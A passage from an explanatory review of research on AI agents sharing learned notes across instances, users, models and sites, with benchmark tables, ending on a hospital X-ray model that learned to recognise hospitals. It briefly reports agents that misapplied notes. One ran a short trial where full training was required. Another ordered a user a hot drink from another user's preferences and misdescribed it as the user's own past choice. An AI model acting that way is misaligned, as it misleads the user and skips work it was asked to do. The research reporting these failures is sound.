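Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled workers resolved 30% more, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. The most skilled workers' output did not change significantly, but their resolution rate and customer ratings fell slightly. New workers who had the tool from the start were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate others took eight to ten months to reach.

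The gains also depended on how common a problem was. The tool shortened conversations by about 10% on the most common topics, 14% on moderately rare ones and 11% on the rarest. It helped less with common problems because experienced workers already know how to do things like reset a password, and less with the rarest because it had too few examples of them. The firm had seen the moderately rare problems many times, but most individual workers had not. This is roughly what the earlier model of rare situations predicts.

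It isn't clear how much of what the tool passed on was local. The links to internal documents were useful only for this firm's software. But the best workers also asked more questions before proposing a solution, which would help in any technical support job, and the tool made workers' English clearer and more natural. Workers who had followed its suggestions closely stayed faster even when it broke down, so they had learned something lasting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not follow workers to new employers or test the tool at another firm, so their study can't separate local knowledge from transferable knowledge.

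*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI assistance shortened conversations and raised customers' ratings, but could also disrupt the work of top performers. These results from a second employer make it less likely that the American results were specific to one firm, but they don't show that a tool trained on one company's conversations would help at another.

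### One employer or many

Pooling lessons within one employer is much easier than pooling them between employers, because the same rules apply to every instance. Under the earlier model of rare situations, a bank that pooled the lessons of a hundred instances would cut failures from unfamiliar situations to a tenth, if its own rules come up in the same pattern as general problems. Pooling the lessons of one instance from each of a hundred banks would help far less if most failures came from missing local knowledge. A large bank could therefore gain a great deal without sharing anything outside. A bakery with a single instance would depend on other firms for any benefit from pooling.

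The gain inside a firm also depends on how often situations recur. At the American software firm, two topics made up half of all conversations and 16 made up more than 90%. This supports the argument that recurring cases are worth learning, but a topic such as payroll can contain hundreds of different problems. If most of a bank's cases are as different from one another as the 97 simulated ones, a rule will save work only when the exact case it covers recurs.

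Some of the workers at the software firm were employed by outside contractors, but they all answered questions about the same products, so lessons could pass between them. Whether workers can pool lessons depends on whose rules they follow, not on who employs them. If one company supplied AI agents to a hundred banks, the situation would be reversed, because the agents would share a supplier but follow a hundred sets of rules.

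The simulated bank's notes would be poorly suited to sharing between such customers. Every bank has customers who lose their wallets, but a rule that names one bank's card and the exact steps to cancel it could lead an agent at another bank to do the wrong thing. A more general note, such as "Check the rules for this card before agreeing to freeze it", would be safe to share. The study's instructions discouraged notes like this by telling agents not to soften a rule or add alternatives. Those instructions suit an agent that works at only one bank, but sharing between banks would require a second, more general version of each lesson.

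Taylor, a co-author of the bank study, has argued elsewhere that companies will capture value by letting agents share knowledge rather than hoarding it. Competing companies have reasons to be more careful. The simulated bank's documents include the offers it makes to customers who are about to leave. Another bank's agent couldn't use those offers to serve its own customers, but that bank's managers could use them to win customers away. A company may therefore want to keep a lesson private even if it wouldn't help another company's agent do its work. Spark can keep separate stores with their own access rules, which would prevent such leaks between companies but would also stop them from sharing general lessons.

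Pooling inside a firm creates its own incentive problem. The best support workers supplied many of the conversations that trained the tool but gained little from using it. They also followed its suggestions more often over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that such workers will come up with fewer new solutions, leaving later versions of the tool with less to learn from. They suggest paying people for what they contribute to training. Instances of a model don't need payment to contribute, but they could have a similar problem if they all follow the same stored rule and none tries anything better.

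## Coding agents given notes from other kinds of task

The simulated bank's rules were too specific to share with other banks. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of notes matters. They gave coding agents notes from other kinds of programming task, with the same experience written up in four ways, from a raw record of commands to a few sentences of advice.

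### Four ways to write up the same work

The study used six benchmarks. LiveCodeBench and Aider Polyglot contain short programming exercises, SWE-bench Verified contains the bug reports described earlier, and Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks. In ReplicationBench, agents try to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, and in MLGym-Bench, they try to improve machine-learning programs.

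The agent first attempted every task without notes. A model judged whether each attempt had succeeded and wrote notes about it in each format. The agent then tried the tasks again, using only notes from benchmarks other than the one it was working on. It usually wrote a short plan, a search program found the three notes closest in meaning to that plan, and the agent read them before starting work.

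| Format | What the note keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Every command and its output, without the agent's reasoning | For a task on predicting house prices: list the data files, read the scoring program, write a program to train a model, get an error because the library rejects one of the options |
| Workflow | A goal and the few commands that mattered | Goal: put four robot-navigation functions in a single file in the R language. Commands: write the whole file in one go |
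| Summary | A description of the task, and a paragraph on what the agent did and why it worked or failed | (Invented for illustration) The task was to predict house prices. The agent used an option without checking that the installed library accepted it, so the program crashed |
| Insight | A title and a few sentences of general advice, with no file names | Read the scoring code first to learn the required format, train on all the labelled data, and adapt to changes in the library |

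### A gain of 18 tasks

With GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, the average score rose from 0.523 without notes to 0.560 with insights. The agent had three tries at each task, and a task counted as solved if any of them succeeded. The published scores correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | No notes | Trajectories | Workflows | Summaries | Insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
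| LiveCodeBench | 100 | 91 | 94 | 92 | 93 | 93 |
| Aider Polyglot | 100 | 47 | 49 | 47 | 46 | 47 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 73 | 77 | 77 | 76 | 77 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 28 | 24 | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| ReplicationBench | 90 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| MLGym-Bench | 12 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 491 | 257 | 262 | 264 | 268 | 275 |

More general formats produced higher totals. Trajectories raised the total slightly but lowered the score on Terminal-Bench from 0.315 to 0.270 and on MLGym-Bench from 0.667 to 0.583.

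Insights produced their largest gain in percentage points, 8.3, on MLGym-Bench, where this amounted to one task out of twelve. Trajectories lowered the result there by one task. If each try counts separately, insights raised the success rate from 43.5% to 45.4%, or 28 more successes in 1,473 tries. Of those 28, 16 came from the astrophysics tasks. On the other five benchmarks together, the gain was about one percentage point.

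Two other models also improved when given insights from their own work. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 0.542 to 0.568, and Qwen3-Coder rose from 0.483 to 0.501. Across the three models and six benchmarks, scores rose in 14 of 18 cases and fell in one. The overall gain is therefore probably real, though few of the individual results would be convincing alone.

### Working habits

GPT-5 then classified how the notes had helped on tasks that the agent had failed without notes but solved with insights. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gain. Most of the rest came from working habits, such as inspecting code before editing it, making small changes, writing a quick test when the project provides none, and following the required output format.

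This breakdown is weaker evidence than the scores because an agent that fails a task may solve it next time by luck, and a model asked how the notes helped will usually give an explanation. In one of the study's examples, the agent had to make Django reject a certain kind of database query. It edited one file and failed without notes, but edited a different file and succeeded when given a note from LiveCodeBench about writing quick tests. Testing may have led it to the right place, but the note contained nothing about where to look.

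Some of the habits may also be less general than they sound. The agent used the same simple program to work on all six benchmarks, and one of GPT-5's categories is for notes on formatting commands and submitting finished work. Those notes would help on any benchmark in the study but could be useless to an agent running on different software. They resemble the bakery agent's knowledge of its bookkeeping program.

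*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) predicts that coding agents will eventually share a universal pool of algorithmic solutions and error patches. Judging by the 5.5%, the algorithms would be of little use to agents doing very different work. But a trick for a programming puzzle was unlikely to help an agent reproduce an astrophysics paper, and two companies in the same trade might have more solutions to share. The error patches look more promising, since GPT-5's categories also include help with missing packages and awkward build tools.

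### Does general wording cause the transfer?

The four formats differ in more than generality. A trajectory, for example, is much longer than an insight, so the agent has more irrelevant text to read. To isolate the effect of generality, Kim and colleagues compared only insights. They asked a model to guess the original task from each insight, then labeled the 30% that made the task easiest to guess as task-specific and the 30% that made it hardest as task-agnostic. On three benchmarks, the agent averaged 0.523 with the task-specific insights and 0.534 with the task-agnostic ones.

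These scores count each try separately, so they aren't comparable with the totals above. The difference is about nine successes in 870 tries, which could easily be due to chance. The agent scored 0.515 on the same benchmarks without notes and 0.543 with the full pool. Having more notes to choose from may therefore matter more than removing the specific ones.

The study also gives a mathematical argument. It represents a note as a list of numbers, the sum of a general part g and a specific part s, and defines the note's abstraction as

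A = |g|² / (|g|² + |s|²)

If the total size of a note is fixed, a higher A means more general and less specific content. The argument's conclusion that the expected gain always rises with A depends on the assumption that specific content is only noise in a new task, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. Taken literally, the conclusion would also make the vaguest advice the best, but advice like "be careful" wouldn't help an agent much, even though it applies everywhere.

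When the next task closely resembles the last, the specific part of a lesson is often the useful part, as with the bank's card rules or SERA's training on a single codebase. The right level of generality depends on how different the next task will be. Similarly, *Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree* (2026) found that web agents' routines from one website often clashed with the layout of another. Its system stores goals, stages and individual actions separately, so an agent can reuse a plan without copying every click. The system's advantage over ordinary notes was greatest on unfamiliar websites and in unfamiliar subject areas.

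### Notes that caused failures

Kim and colleagues also examined tasks that the agent solved without notes but failed with them, and found three main kinds of negative transfer:

- **Misleading resemblance.** The note came from a task that looked similar but worked differently, and the agent adopted its assumptions.
- **False confidence.** The note recommended checking the work, and the agent trusted its own superficial checks instead of the task's actual requirements.
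- **Misplaced good practice.** The agent followed a routine that had worked before, even though it conflicted with the new task.

In one exercise, the agent had to write C++ functions that convert an age in seconds into years on each planet. It had a workflow note from an R task where the agent had written the whole solution to one file. It overwrote the existing C++ files in the same way, without checking how they were organised, and failed.

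Insights worded in general terms can still lead to such mistakes. In another task, the agent had to improve a maze-solving program and produce five trained versions of it. One insight was to check that the necessary data and model files existed before running experiments. The agent used this to justify a short trial run instead of full training, and failed again.

Tang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Agent KB*, tested agents on GAIA, a set of 165 questions for general assistants, with and without a shared pool of notes from other collections of research and reasoning questions. With the notes, agents using GPT-4.1 correctly answered 25 questions they had previously failed, but failed 15 they had previously answered correctly. For Claude 3.7, the figures were 22 and 11. Some answers would have changed on a second run anyway, so the notes probably did not cause all of these changes. If they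 did, misapplied notes cancelled at least half of the benefit.

In the coding study, two attempts to choose or adapt notes more carefully helped the agent less than simply giving it the three closest matches. On three benchmarks, the agent scored 0.584 without notes and 0.630 with the three closest matches. It scored 0.598 when a model picked the best three of 20 candidates, and 0.608 when a model rewrote the notes to suit the task. Kim and colleagues suspect that it is hard to predict at the start of a long task what the agent will need to know later.

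### Larger pools

The average score rose as Kim and colleagues enlarged the pool of notes from a quarter of its full size to the whole. It also generally rose as they drew notes from more benchmarks, and was highest with nine. They think a larger and more varied pool is more likely to contain something relevant, as the earlier model of rare situations also predicts. But the pool held only a few hundred notes, so the experiment can't show how quickly returns would diminish across a million instances.

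Having more notes available doesn't mean the agent should read more of them. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the kind of note that the coding study calls an insight. On a simulated shopping website, its agent succeeded 39.0% of the time without notes and 49.7% with notes from the most similar past task. With notes from two, three and four past tasks, the success rate fell to 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4%. A large pool is therefore useful mainly because it offers a better match, provided the agent can find it.

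Kim and colleagues also compared their pool with these two earlier systems on 290 tasks. The agent solved 174 without notes, 179 with 97 ReasoningBank notes from the same benchmark, 182 with Agent KB's 5,899 notes, and 187 with 431 insights from other benchmarks. Notes from elsewhere helped at least as much as notes from the same benchmark, although the pools differed in size. This is weak evidence about the value of local knowledge, because two tasks in one benchmark may involve different codebases.

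### Notes written by another model

The coding study also tested whether models can use each other's notes. This was a harder test than the swap in the bank study, because each model drew its own conclusions from its own attempts. These are average scores on three benchmarks, counting each try separately:

| Model doing the tasks | No notes | Another model's notes | Its own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
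| GPT-5-mini | 0.515 | 0.518 (DeepSeek), 0.528 (Qwen) | 0.543 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 0.501 (GPT-5-mini) | 0.511 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.402 | 0.413 (GPT-5-mini) | 0.413 |

Another model's notes always helped a little, but on average only about half as much as the model's own.

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCollab*, found that notes from another model could lower a model's score. They tested small, older models on mathematics and short programming problems. A model with 7 billion weights averaged 57.1% without notes, 59.8% with its own notes and 55.0% with notes from a 32-billion-weight model in the same family. A small model from a different family averaged 41.7% without notes, 45.6% with its own and 36.3% with the large model's. Chang and colleagues think the notes mixed useful methods with habits of the model that wrote them, such as its usual ways of solving a problem. The large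 model may also have left out steps that a small one needs.

As a remedy, MemCollab has different models attempt the same problem. A model then compares a better attempt with a worse one and writes down what to do and what to avoid. In one probability problem, the failed attempt wrongly treated events as independent, while the successful one worked through the cases in order. The resulting note helped an agent avoid the same mistake in another problem. With such notes, the 7-billion-weight model averaged 71.6% and the small model from the other family 53.9%.

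The 7-billion-weight model reached 67.5% with notes that compared only its own attempts, so most of its improvement came from comparing attempts and less from involving a second model. The other small model gained much less from such notes, reaching only 45.0%, so it seems to have needed the large model's help.

Copies of one model can pool notes without this mismatch, at least until the developer replaces the model. But they also share blind spots, so comparing their attempts may not reveal a mistake they all make.

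### Earlier tests across websites

Some of the work that the coding study builds on reports transfer between websites, but the agents could learn from the site they were working on. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had agents turn successful attempts into reusable routines, with placeholders for details such as product names. An agent that had learned to find a place on a map could build on that routine to look up the place's postcode. The paper reports gains of 8.9 to 14.0 percentage points on new tasks, websites and subject areas. But each website had its own notes, which the agent collected during the test. The gains therefore show that an agent can quickly learn its way around an unfamiliar website, but not that lessons from one website help on another.

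Ouyang and colleagues also let their agents take notes during the test, including on 29 tasks that each required several websites. Without notes, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved three of these tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two and Claude 3.7 solved none. With Agent Workflow Memory, each Gemini model solved one and Claude solved none. With ReasoningBank, each Gemini model solved four and Claude solved one. ReasoningBank's gain over no notes is only one or two tasks per model, though Ouyang and colleagues call it notable.

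Agent KB is a better test of transfer, because its notes came from separate collections of tasks, though the tasks were of broadly the same kind. With GPT-4.1, the agent answered 91 of the GAIA questions without the system and 101 with it. But the system also gave the agent a second attempt after feedback, which the comparison agent didn't get. When Tang and colleagues removed the step that retrieves notes, the agent still answered 95 questions, so the notes seem to account for about six of the ten extra answers. With raw logs instead of the more general notes, it answered 96. This is consistent with the coding study's finding that raw records are a poor way to share lessons.

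### Stronger models may already have these habits

If pooling notes mainly spreads good working habits, it should help less with models that already have them. Two of the studies let us compare a weaker and a stronger model from the same family, although their notes came from the same websites, codebases or kinds of problem as the tasks.

| Model | Test | Success without notes | Success with notes | Share of failures removed |
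|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Websites | 40.5% | 48.8% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Websites | 46.7% | 53.9% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 34.2% | 38.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 54.0% | 57.4% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Mathematics and code | 57.1% | 71.6% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Mathematics and code | 70.8% | 79.6% | 30% |

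The stronger model gained fewer percentage points each time, but the notes removed nearly the same share of its failures. Tang and colleagues' figures hardly support their claim that more capable models gain more because they make better use of the notes. When the researchers gave agents more steps to fix bugs, all five models gained between 3.0 and 4.3 points.

None of these models is close to the best available in late 2026. Newer coding agents may have learned during training to inspect and test code, in which case such notes would help them less. The earlier tests of Claude Code, Codex and Claude Sonnet 5 don't show whether this is true, because the notes in those tests were mostly about a particular codebase or bank.

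A developer might also get much of the benefit without pooling anything. If the useful lessons amount to a dozen habits, the developer could write them into every agent's instructions once, or reward them in training. Kim and colleagues didn't compare their notes with a fixed page of good advice, so it isn't clear whether the agent benefited from three notes chosen for the task or just from a reminder to check its work.

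### Benchmarks and employers

The benchmarks in the coding study differ more in the kinds of work they cover than most pairs of software companies do, so the study may understate how many specific lessons would transfer between companies. A firm that builds online shops, for example, could probably use another such firm's fix for a payment library. But benchmark tasks usually come with enough information for an outsider to attempt them, and they depend less on unwritten house rules. The tests would therefore rarely detect the trouble an agent could cause by bringing one company's approval process or logging format to another.

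A test between employers might therefore find more specific lessons that help, and also more that harm. A rough first version could use SWE-bench Verified, where an agent would take notes on eleven of the twelve projects and then work on the last one.

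## Personal assistants that share methods but not preferences

A personal assistant can mistake one user's preference for a general rule, just as an agent might wrongly apply one company's approval process at another. Booking a flight takes much the same steps for everyone, but some travellers want economy and others want business class. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, a memory system that puts methods in a pool every user's agent can read and keeps preferences with the user who has them.

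### From one session to a shared pool

Each user has a separate agent instance with two collections of notes, one for methods and one for preferences. After a session, a language model compares the session with up to five similar methods already in that user's collection. It can add a method, rewrite or delete an old one, or change nothing. The model is instructed to replace every specific value, such as a name, price or product, with a blank, and to record which preferences matter but not what they are. In an invented example, an order for iced tea with half sugar might become: "To order {drink}, look up the user's preferred temperature and sweetness, set both options, and check the order before paying."

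Only changes to the user's own methods go on to the shared pool. The model compares them with similar methods in the pool and decides separately what to change there. In coding tests, this produced pools of 19 methods on average, compared with 76 when the model wrote to the pool directly from raw sessions and 474 when it could only add notes. The agent scored nearly four points higher with the smallest pools.

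For each new task, the agent receives up to five methods from its user's own collection and the pool combined. Those with the closest scope come first. On a shopping website, for example, methods from that website take priority over those from related websites. The agent also receives up to ten of its user's preferences and can search for more while it works, but it can't see other users' preferences.

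### What sharing added

The main test used *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which has 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. An agent has to work out these preferences from scattered conversations and records of past orders and searches. The tasks involve deliveries, local services and travel. Hu and colleagues ran 771 of them three times under five conditions, with four models. The collections of methods started empty and grew only from fully successful tasks.

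| What the agent could use | Qwen 3.6-27B | DeepSeek v4-flash | Gemma 4-26B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.0% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 8.7% |
| The user's own preferences | 26.9% | 22.8% | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| Also the user's own methods | 26.9% | 22.6% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Also shared methods (ShareMem) | 29.1% | 25.0% | 19.7% | 23.1% |
| Also other users' preferences | 25.9% | 24.0% | 18.2% | 23.0% |

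A user's own preferences raised success by 15 points on average across the four models, and shared methods added another 1.8. The benchmark is about preferences, so this ratio is weak evidence about ordinary office work. A user's own methods made almost no difference, probably because there were so few of them. Each user had about 14 tasks and the agent succeeded at about a quarter of them, so by the end of a run it had learned from only about four successes. The shared pool was built from more than 200 successes, but it added only about two points with Qwen.

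ShareMem also did worse than giving Qwen the user's whole history to read, so its searches must have missed important information about the user. Finding that information might help more than sharing methods.

Hu and colleagues ran two more tests. In Mind2Web, an agent chooses the next click or entry on recorded pages from real websites. The researchers divided the tasks among 20 simulated users so that no user had practice examples from the website they were tested on. In MemoryCode, an agent writes code for a user who has stated coding rules, such as how to name functions, over many earlier sessions. Mind2Web scores are the percentage of steps the agent got right, and MemoryCode scores measure how well it followed the rules, out of 100.

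| Test and memory | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemma | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web: no memory | 36.9 | 36.8 | 32.2 | 38.1 |
| Web: own methods | 43.1 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 45.3 |
| Web: also shared methods | 47.2 | 48.0 | 43.1 | 47.6 |
| Code: own preferences | 59.8 | 77.5 | 56.9 | 64.1 |
| Code: also own methods | 66.4 | 78.4 | 56.2 | 68.1 |
| Code: also shared methods | 69.3 | 78.5 | 57.6 | 69.0 |
| Code: also others' preferences | 67.4 | 77.2 | 50.1 | 63.0 |

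On the web tasks, the users' own methods raised Qwen's score by 6.2 points, even though they all came from other websites. Some of that gain may come from seeing what a correct answer looks like in this test. Sharing methods between users added another 4.1 points, mostly through methods from the same website as the task. This knowledge is local to a website but useful to everyone who visits it, like the quirks of the bakery's bookkeeping program.

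In the coding tests, the methods seem to have helped mainly by prompting the agent to look up the user's rules. When Qwen could read only the ten preferences it received at the start, its own and shared methods together raised its score by 1.4 points. When it could also search for more preferences while it worked, they raised it by 9.5 points. In one of the three sets of coding tasks, the shared pool ended up with a single method, and the agent still did better with it than with pools of 82 or 493.

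Knowing which local facts to look up is transferable and might reconcile Patel's two claims. But the agents may not have discovered this themselves, because in the service tasks, at least, the researchers' instructions for writing notes already required each method to list the preferences to look up. A fixed reminder to look up preferences might have achieved much of the effect.

### Users who already know the website

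Hu and colleagues also tested directly when pooling helps. They kept the practice examples and test tasks the same and changed only which user each belonged to. In the first version, no user had experience with the website they were tested on. In the second, users had such experience for 50% of their tasks, and in the third, for 99%. Qwen's gain from sharing fell from 4.1 points in the first version to 1.3 in the second and −0.1 in the third.

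The earlier model of rare situations would predict this, since other people's experience helps only with situations an agent hasn't met. If sharing didn't help with tasks a user's own experience covered, and that experience covered half the tasks, the remaining gain should have been about two points, which is not far from the 1.3 measured.

The third version also suggests that an agent needs little experience with any one website. The researchers divided 1,009 practice tasks from more than 50 websites among 20 users, dealing out each website's tasks in turn, so a user would typically have had only one or two from any given website. Having those few seems to have been about as useful as having everyone's. If so, a large pool helps on this kind of task because it covers more websites, and extra examples from the same website add very little.

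### Sharing poor examples

The practice examples in the main web test were human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced them with an agent's own attempts, including its mistakes, ShareMem's score fell by 5.9 points, while the score of agents using only their own methods fell by 1.5. This shrank the gain from sharing from 4.7 points to 0.3. Agents without sharing may have lost less only because their methods came from other websites and so mattered less to begin with.

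In a test closer to real use, the agents started with no methods and learned from their own attempts as they worked. With sharing, they got 37.8% to 39.0% of steps right, depending on how good an attempt had to be before they could learn from it. Without sharing, they got 34.7% to 37.3%, and Qwen with no memory had scored 36.9% on the same tasks. Most of the benefit in the main test therefore depended on having good examples. Even these modest results may overstate how well the system would work in practice, because it selected attempts by comparing them with the correct answers, while a real assistant would often have to guess whether it had done well.

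### A hot tea for someone who wanted ice

In the condition that shared everything, the agent could also see other users' preferences. These were labeled by user, and the agent had instructions not to copy other users' choices. Some agents copied them anyway. One ordered a hot milk tea because another user had once done so, although its own user's preferences specified extra ice. It also described the hot drink as its own user's past choice. Another agent booked a business-class ticket for someone who should have had economy.

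Hu and colleagues had a model look for such cases among the failed tasks, and counted only those it confirmed in three further checks. It found them in 3.5% of failures on the service tasks and 3.4% on the coding tasks. The rate varied widely between models. On the coding tasks, it was 0.3% for DeepSeek and 10.7% for Gemma. The true rates may be higher, because the first search could have missed cases, and misuse that didn't cause a failure wasn't counted.

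Misuse doesn't fully explain why sharing preferences lowered scores. On the service tasks, Gemini and DeepSeek misused other people's preferences most often, but their scores fell the least when the researchers shared preferences between users. Other users' preferences can also crowd out the user's own. The system normally reserved seven of the ten places for the user's own preferences. Without that rule, the user's own preferences filled fewer than two places on average, and performance fell.

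Keeping preferences in separate stores prevents both problems, but an agent can still apply a preference to the wrong person within a single conversation. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents that correctly remember what their user likes, then apply it to other people or to a decision the user is making with someone else.

### Telling a method from a preference

ShareMem depends on a language model to decide which details to blank out, and Hu and colleagues don't report how often it gets this wrong. Some evidence comes from a similar system, FederatedSkill (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), in which agents keep written instructions called skills and send only their edits to a central server. The researchers listed 1,123 sensitive details from the agents' work and found that 5% could be recovered from the edits, compared with 52% from an ordinary summary of the same work. They also planted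 fake personal details, such as names and identity numbers, and none survived.

So a model can remove most specific values when told to, but whether it should depends on who will read the note. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives its editing model nearly the opposite instruction, which is to keep file names, network addresses and other facts about the environment, and leave out general good practice that an agent already knows. This makes sense because all the agents in the paper's test work in the same environment.

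FederatedSkill has an example of each outcome. In one set of planning tasks, an agent running on the model Qwen wrote a rule for calculating a starting backlog that referred to "Week 4". It later changed this to "first period", and the general version helped an agent running on another model, Kimi, pass a task it had failed when learning alone. In another set, the server gave the Kimi agent a table of field names from earlier tasks about subjects such as shops and schools. When a task about data centres required the name "decommissioned_servers", the agent used the generic "removed_ids" and failed. The Qwen agent, which had never received the table, read the right name in the task and passed.

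Some local knowledge is neither a method nor a preference. For example, the delay in card takings at the bakery's second shop is a fact about a bank. If a system removed the shop and the delay, it would have nothing left to store. An office assistant would need somewhere to keep such facts and a rule about which colleagues' agents could read them.

The other assumption is that somebody already knows the scopes. In ShareMem's tests, they came from labels such as the name of the website. The labels made little difference, perhaps because similarity alone already found many methods from the right website. Compared with ranking all methods by similarity, using the labels raised Qwen's score on the web tasks by 0.9 points and lowered Gemma's by 0.2. Such a label also records where a method came from, which may differ from where it works. A trick for one airline's calendar might work on every website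 that uses the same calendar software.

### Working out where a rule holds

Several systems from 2026 try to infer from evidence how widely a lesson applies. The most explicit is FedWorld, from Hou (2026). Each site turns its experience into rules that state a situation, an action and its effect. For example, cancelling an order after it has shipped leads to a refund at one shop and store credit at another. A server counts the sites that support or contradict each rule, leaving out those where the situation can't arise. A rule counts as shared if at least three sites support it, they make up at least 60% of the eligible sites, and no more than 10% contradict it. Otherwise the server may assign it to a group of similar sites or to a single site, or withhold it as unresolved. An agent uses a shared rule only where it has no reliable rule of its own.

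Hou tested this on 11 simulated shops and airlines with different policies, and on 12 simulated households.

| Test | Own rules only | Everyone's rules | FedWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops and airlines: effect predicted correctly, site agrees with majority | 73.1% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Shops and airlines: site differs from majority | 69.4% | 55.6% | 72.2% |
| Shops and airlines: tasks completed | 51.2% | 54.8% | 62.4% |
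| Households: site agrees with majority | 70.4% | 90.6% | 92.2% |
| Households: site differs from majority | 65.3% | 43.1% | 68.1% |
| Households: tasks completed | 44.7% | 48.6% | 59.3% |

Pooling everyone's rules raised average success but harmed sites that differed from the majority. A company that looked only at the average would have missed the harm. FedWorld kept all of the benefit, and the sites that differed from the majority did slightly better on average than with their own rules alone. But it needs rules that use a fixed vocabulary and always have the same effects, and most of what an agent learns in an office doesn't meet those requirements. FedWorld can also still give an individual site the wrong rule. A rule can count as shared even if one eligible site in ten contradicts it, so a site where the rule is wrong would receive it if it had not yet learned its own.

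Agents could correct some of these errors as they use their notes. The system in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) checks whether a note's stated conditions matched the situation in which an agent used it, and adds an "avoid when" condition if they didn't. *MemCo* (2026) is stricter about which notes it admits, adding a local note to its shared memory only after the combined evidence passes a statistical test.

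FederatedSkill's server writes a separate set of skills for each agent instead of sorting rules by scope. On 41 tasks, agents running on three different models solved 20, 20 and 16 when each learned alone. They solved 20, 23 and 18 with one common set of skills, and 24, 27 and 23 with tailored sets. Tailoring the skills therefore added more solved tasks than sharing a common set did. These tasks came from only five of the benchmark's 20 groups, and the system's gain on them was more than twice its gain overall. The agents differed in their models, not their employers, so the result measures the benefit of fitting lessons to a model.

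SkillClaw has no scopes. Eight simulated users share one set of skills, and each night the system tests proposed changes on that day's tasks and keeps those that do better. Over six days, scores rose by 6 to 12 points in four kinds of work. Part of this was probably luck, because the whole eight-point gain in safety tasks, and 4.6 of the 11.8 points in search tasks, followed nights when the system had changed nothing and just scored higher on a retest. Ma and colleagues didn't compare the shared set with separate sets for each user. With this kind of nightly test, the system could keep a change that helps six users and harms two.

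*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, November 2026) tests MIXUA, a system that assigns each lesson a scope when writing it: one user with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everyone. The system first separates out private material so that private details can't go straight into a shared note. In the third round of tasks, agents succeeded 72.0% of the time with no memory, 85.5% with a single store for everyone, and 89.8% with the four scopes and a regular review of where each lesson belonged. On tasks that no agent had tried before, the four scopes added 10.1 points and the single store added 5.5.

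Most of the improvement on repeated tasks thus came from sharing without scopes, perhaps because the users had the same tasks and differed only in how they wanted the results written up. Scopes mattered much more for those preferences. Agents followed 89% of them with four scopes and 11% with the single store, which was no better than having no memory. Even with four scopes and the review, in 3.6% of checks one user's preference was in memory that another user's agent could read.

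## Hospital models and household robots moved to new sites

Agents can sort lessons by scope only if the lessons are readable. A model that learns directly from data produces no rules for a server to check, so it can depend on something local without anyone noticing. Medical researchers documented a clear case of this in 2018.

### An X-ray model that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each neural network by its *AUC*, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. AUC is 0.5 for guessing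 and 1 for a perfect detector.

| Trained on | NIH images | Mount Sinai images | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 in a joint test on new images from the two, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. If set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, it would have wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia in the joint test and 77% in Indiana.

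This network did much better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. In the joint test, about 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Given pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, someone who knew only which hospital each image came from would rank nearly three quarters of them correctly (0.92 × 0.80). They would have to guess on the quarter or so of pairs in which both images came from the same hospital, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for this rule.

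They then trained a network solely to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 96% of the Indiana ones. One strong clue was a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the picture to distinguish left from right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect that the hospitals differ in how they take, process and compress their images.

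Local practice accounted for part of the gap in pneumonia rates. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were of patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled its reports also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

### How a local regularity helps at home and misleads elsewhere

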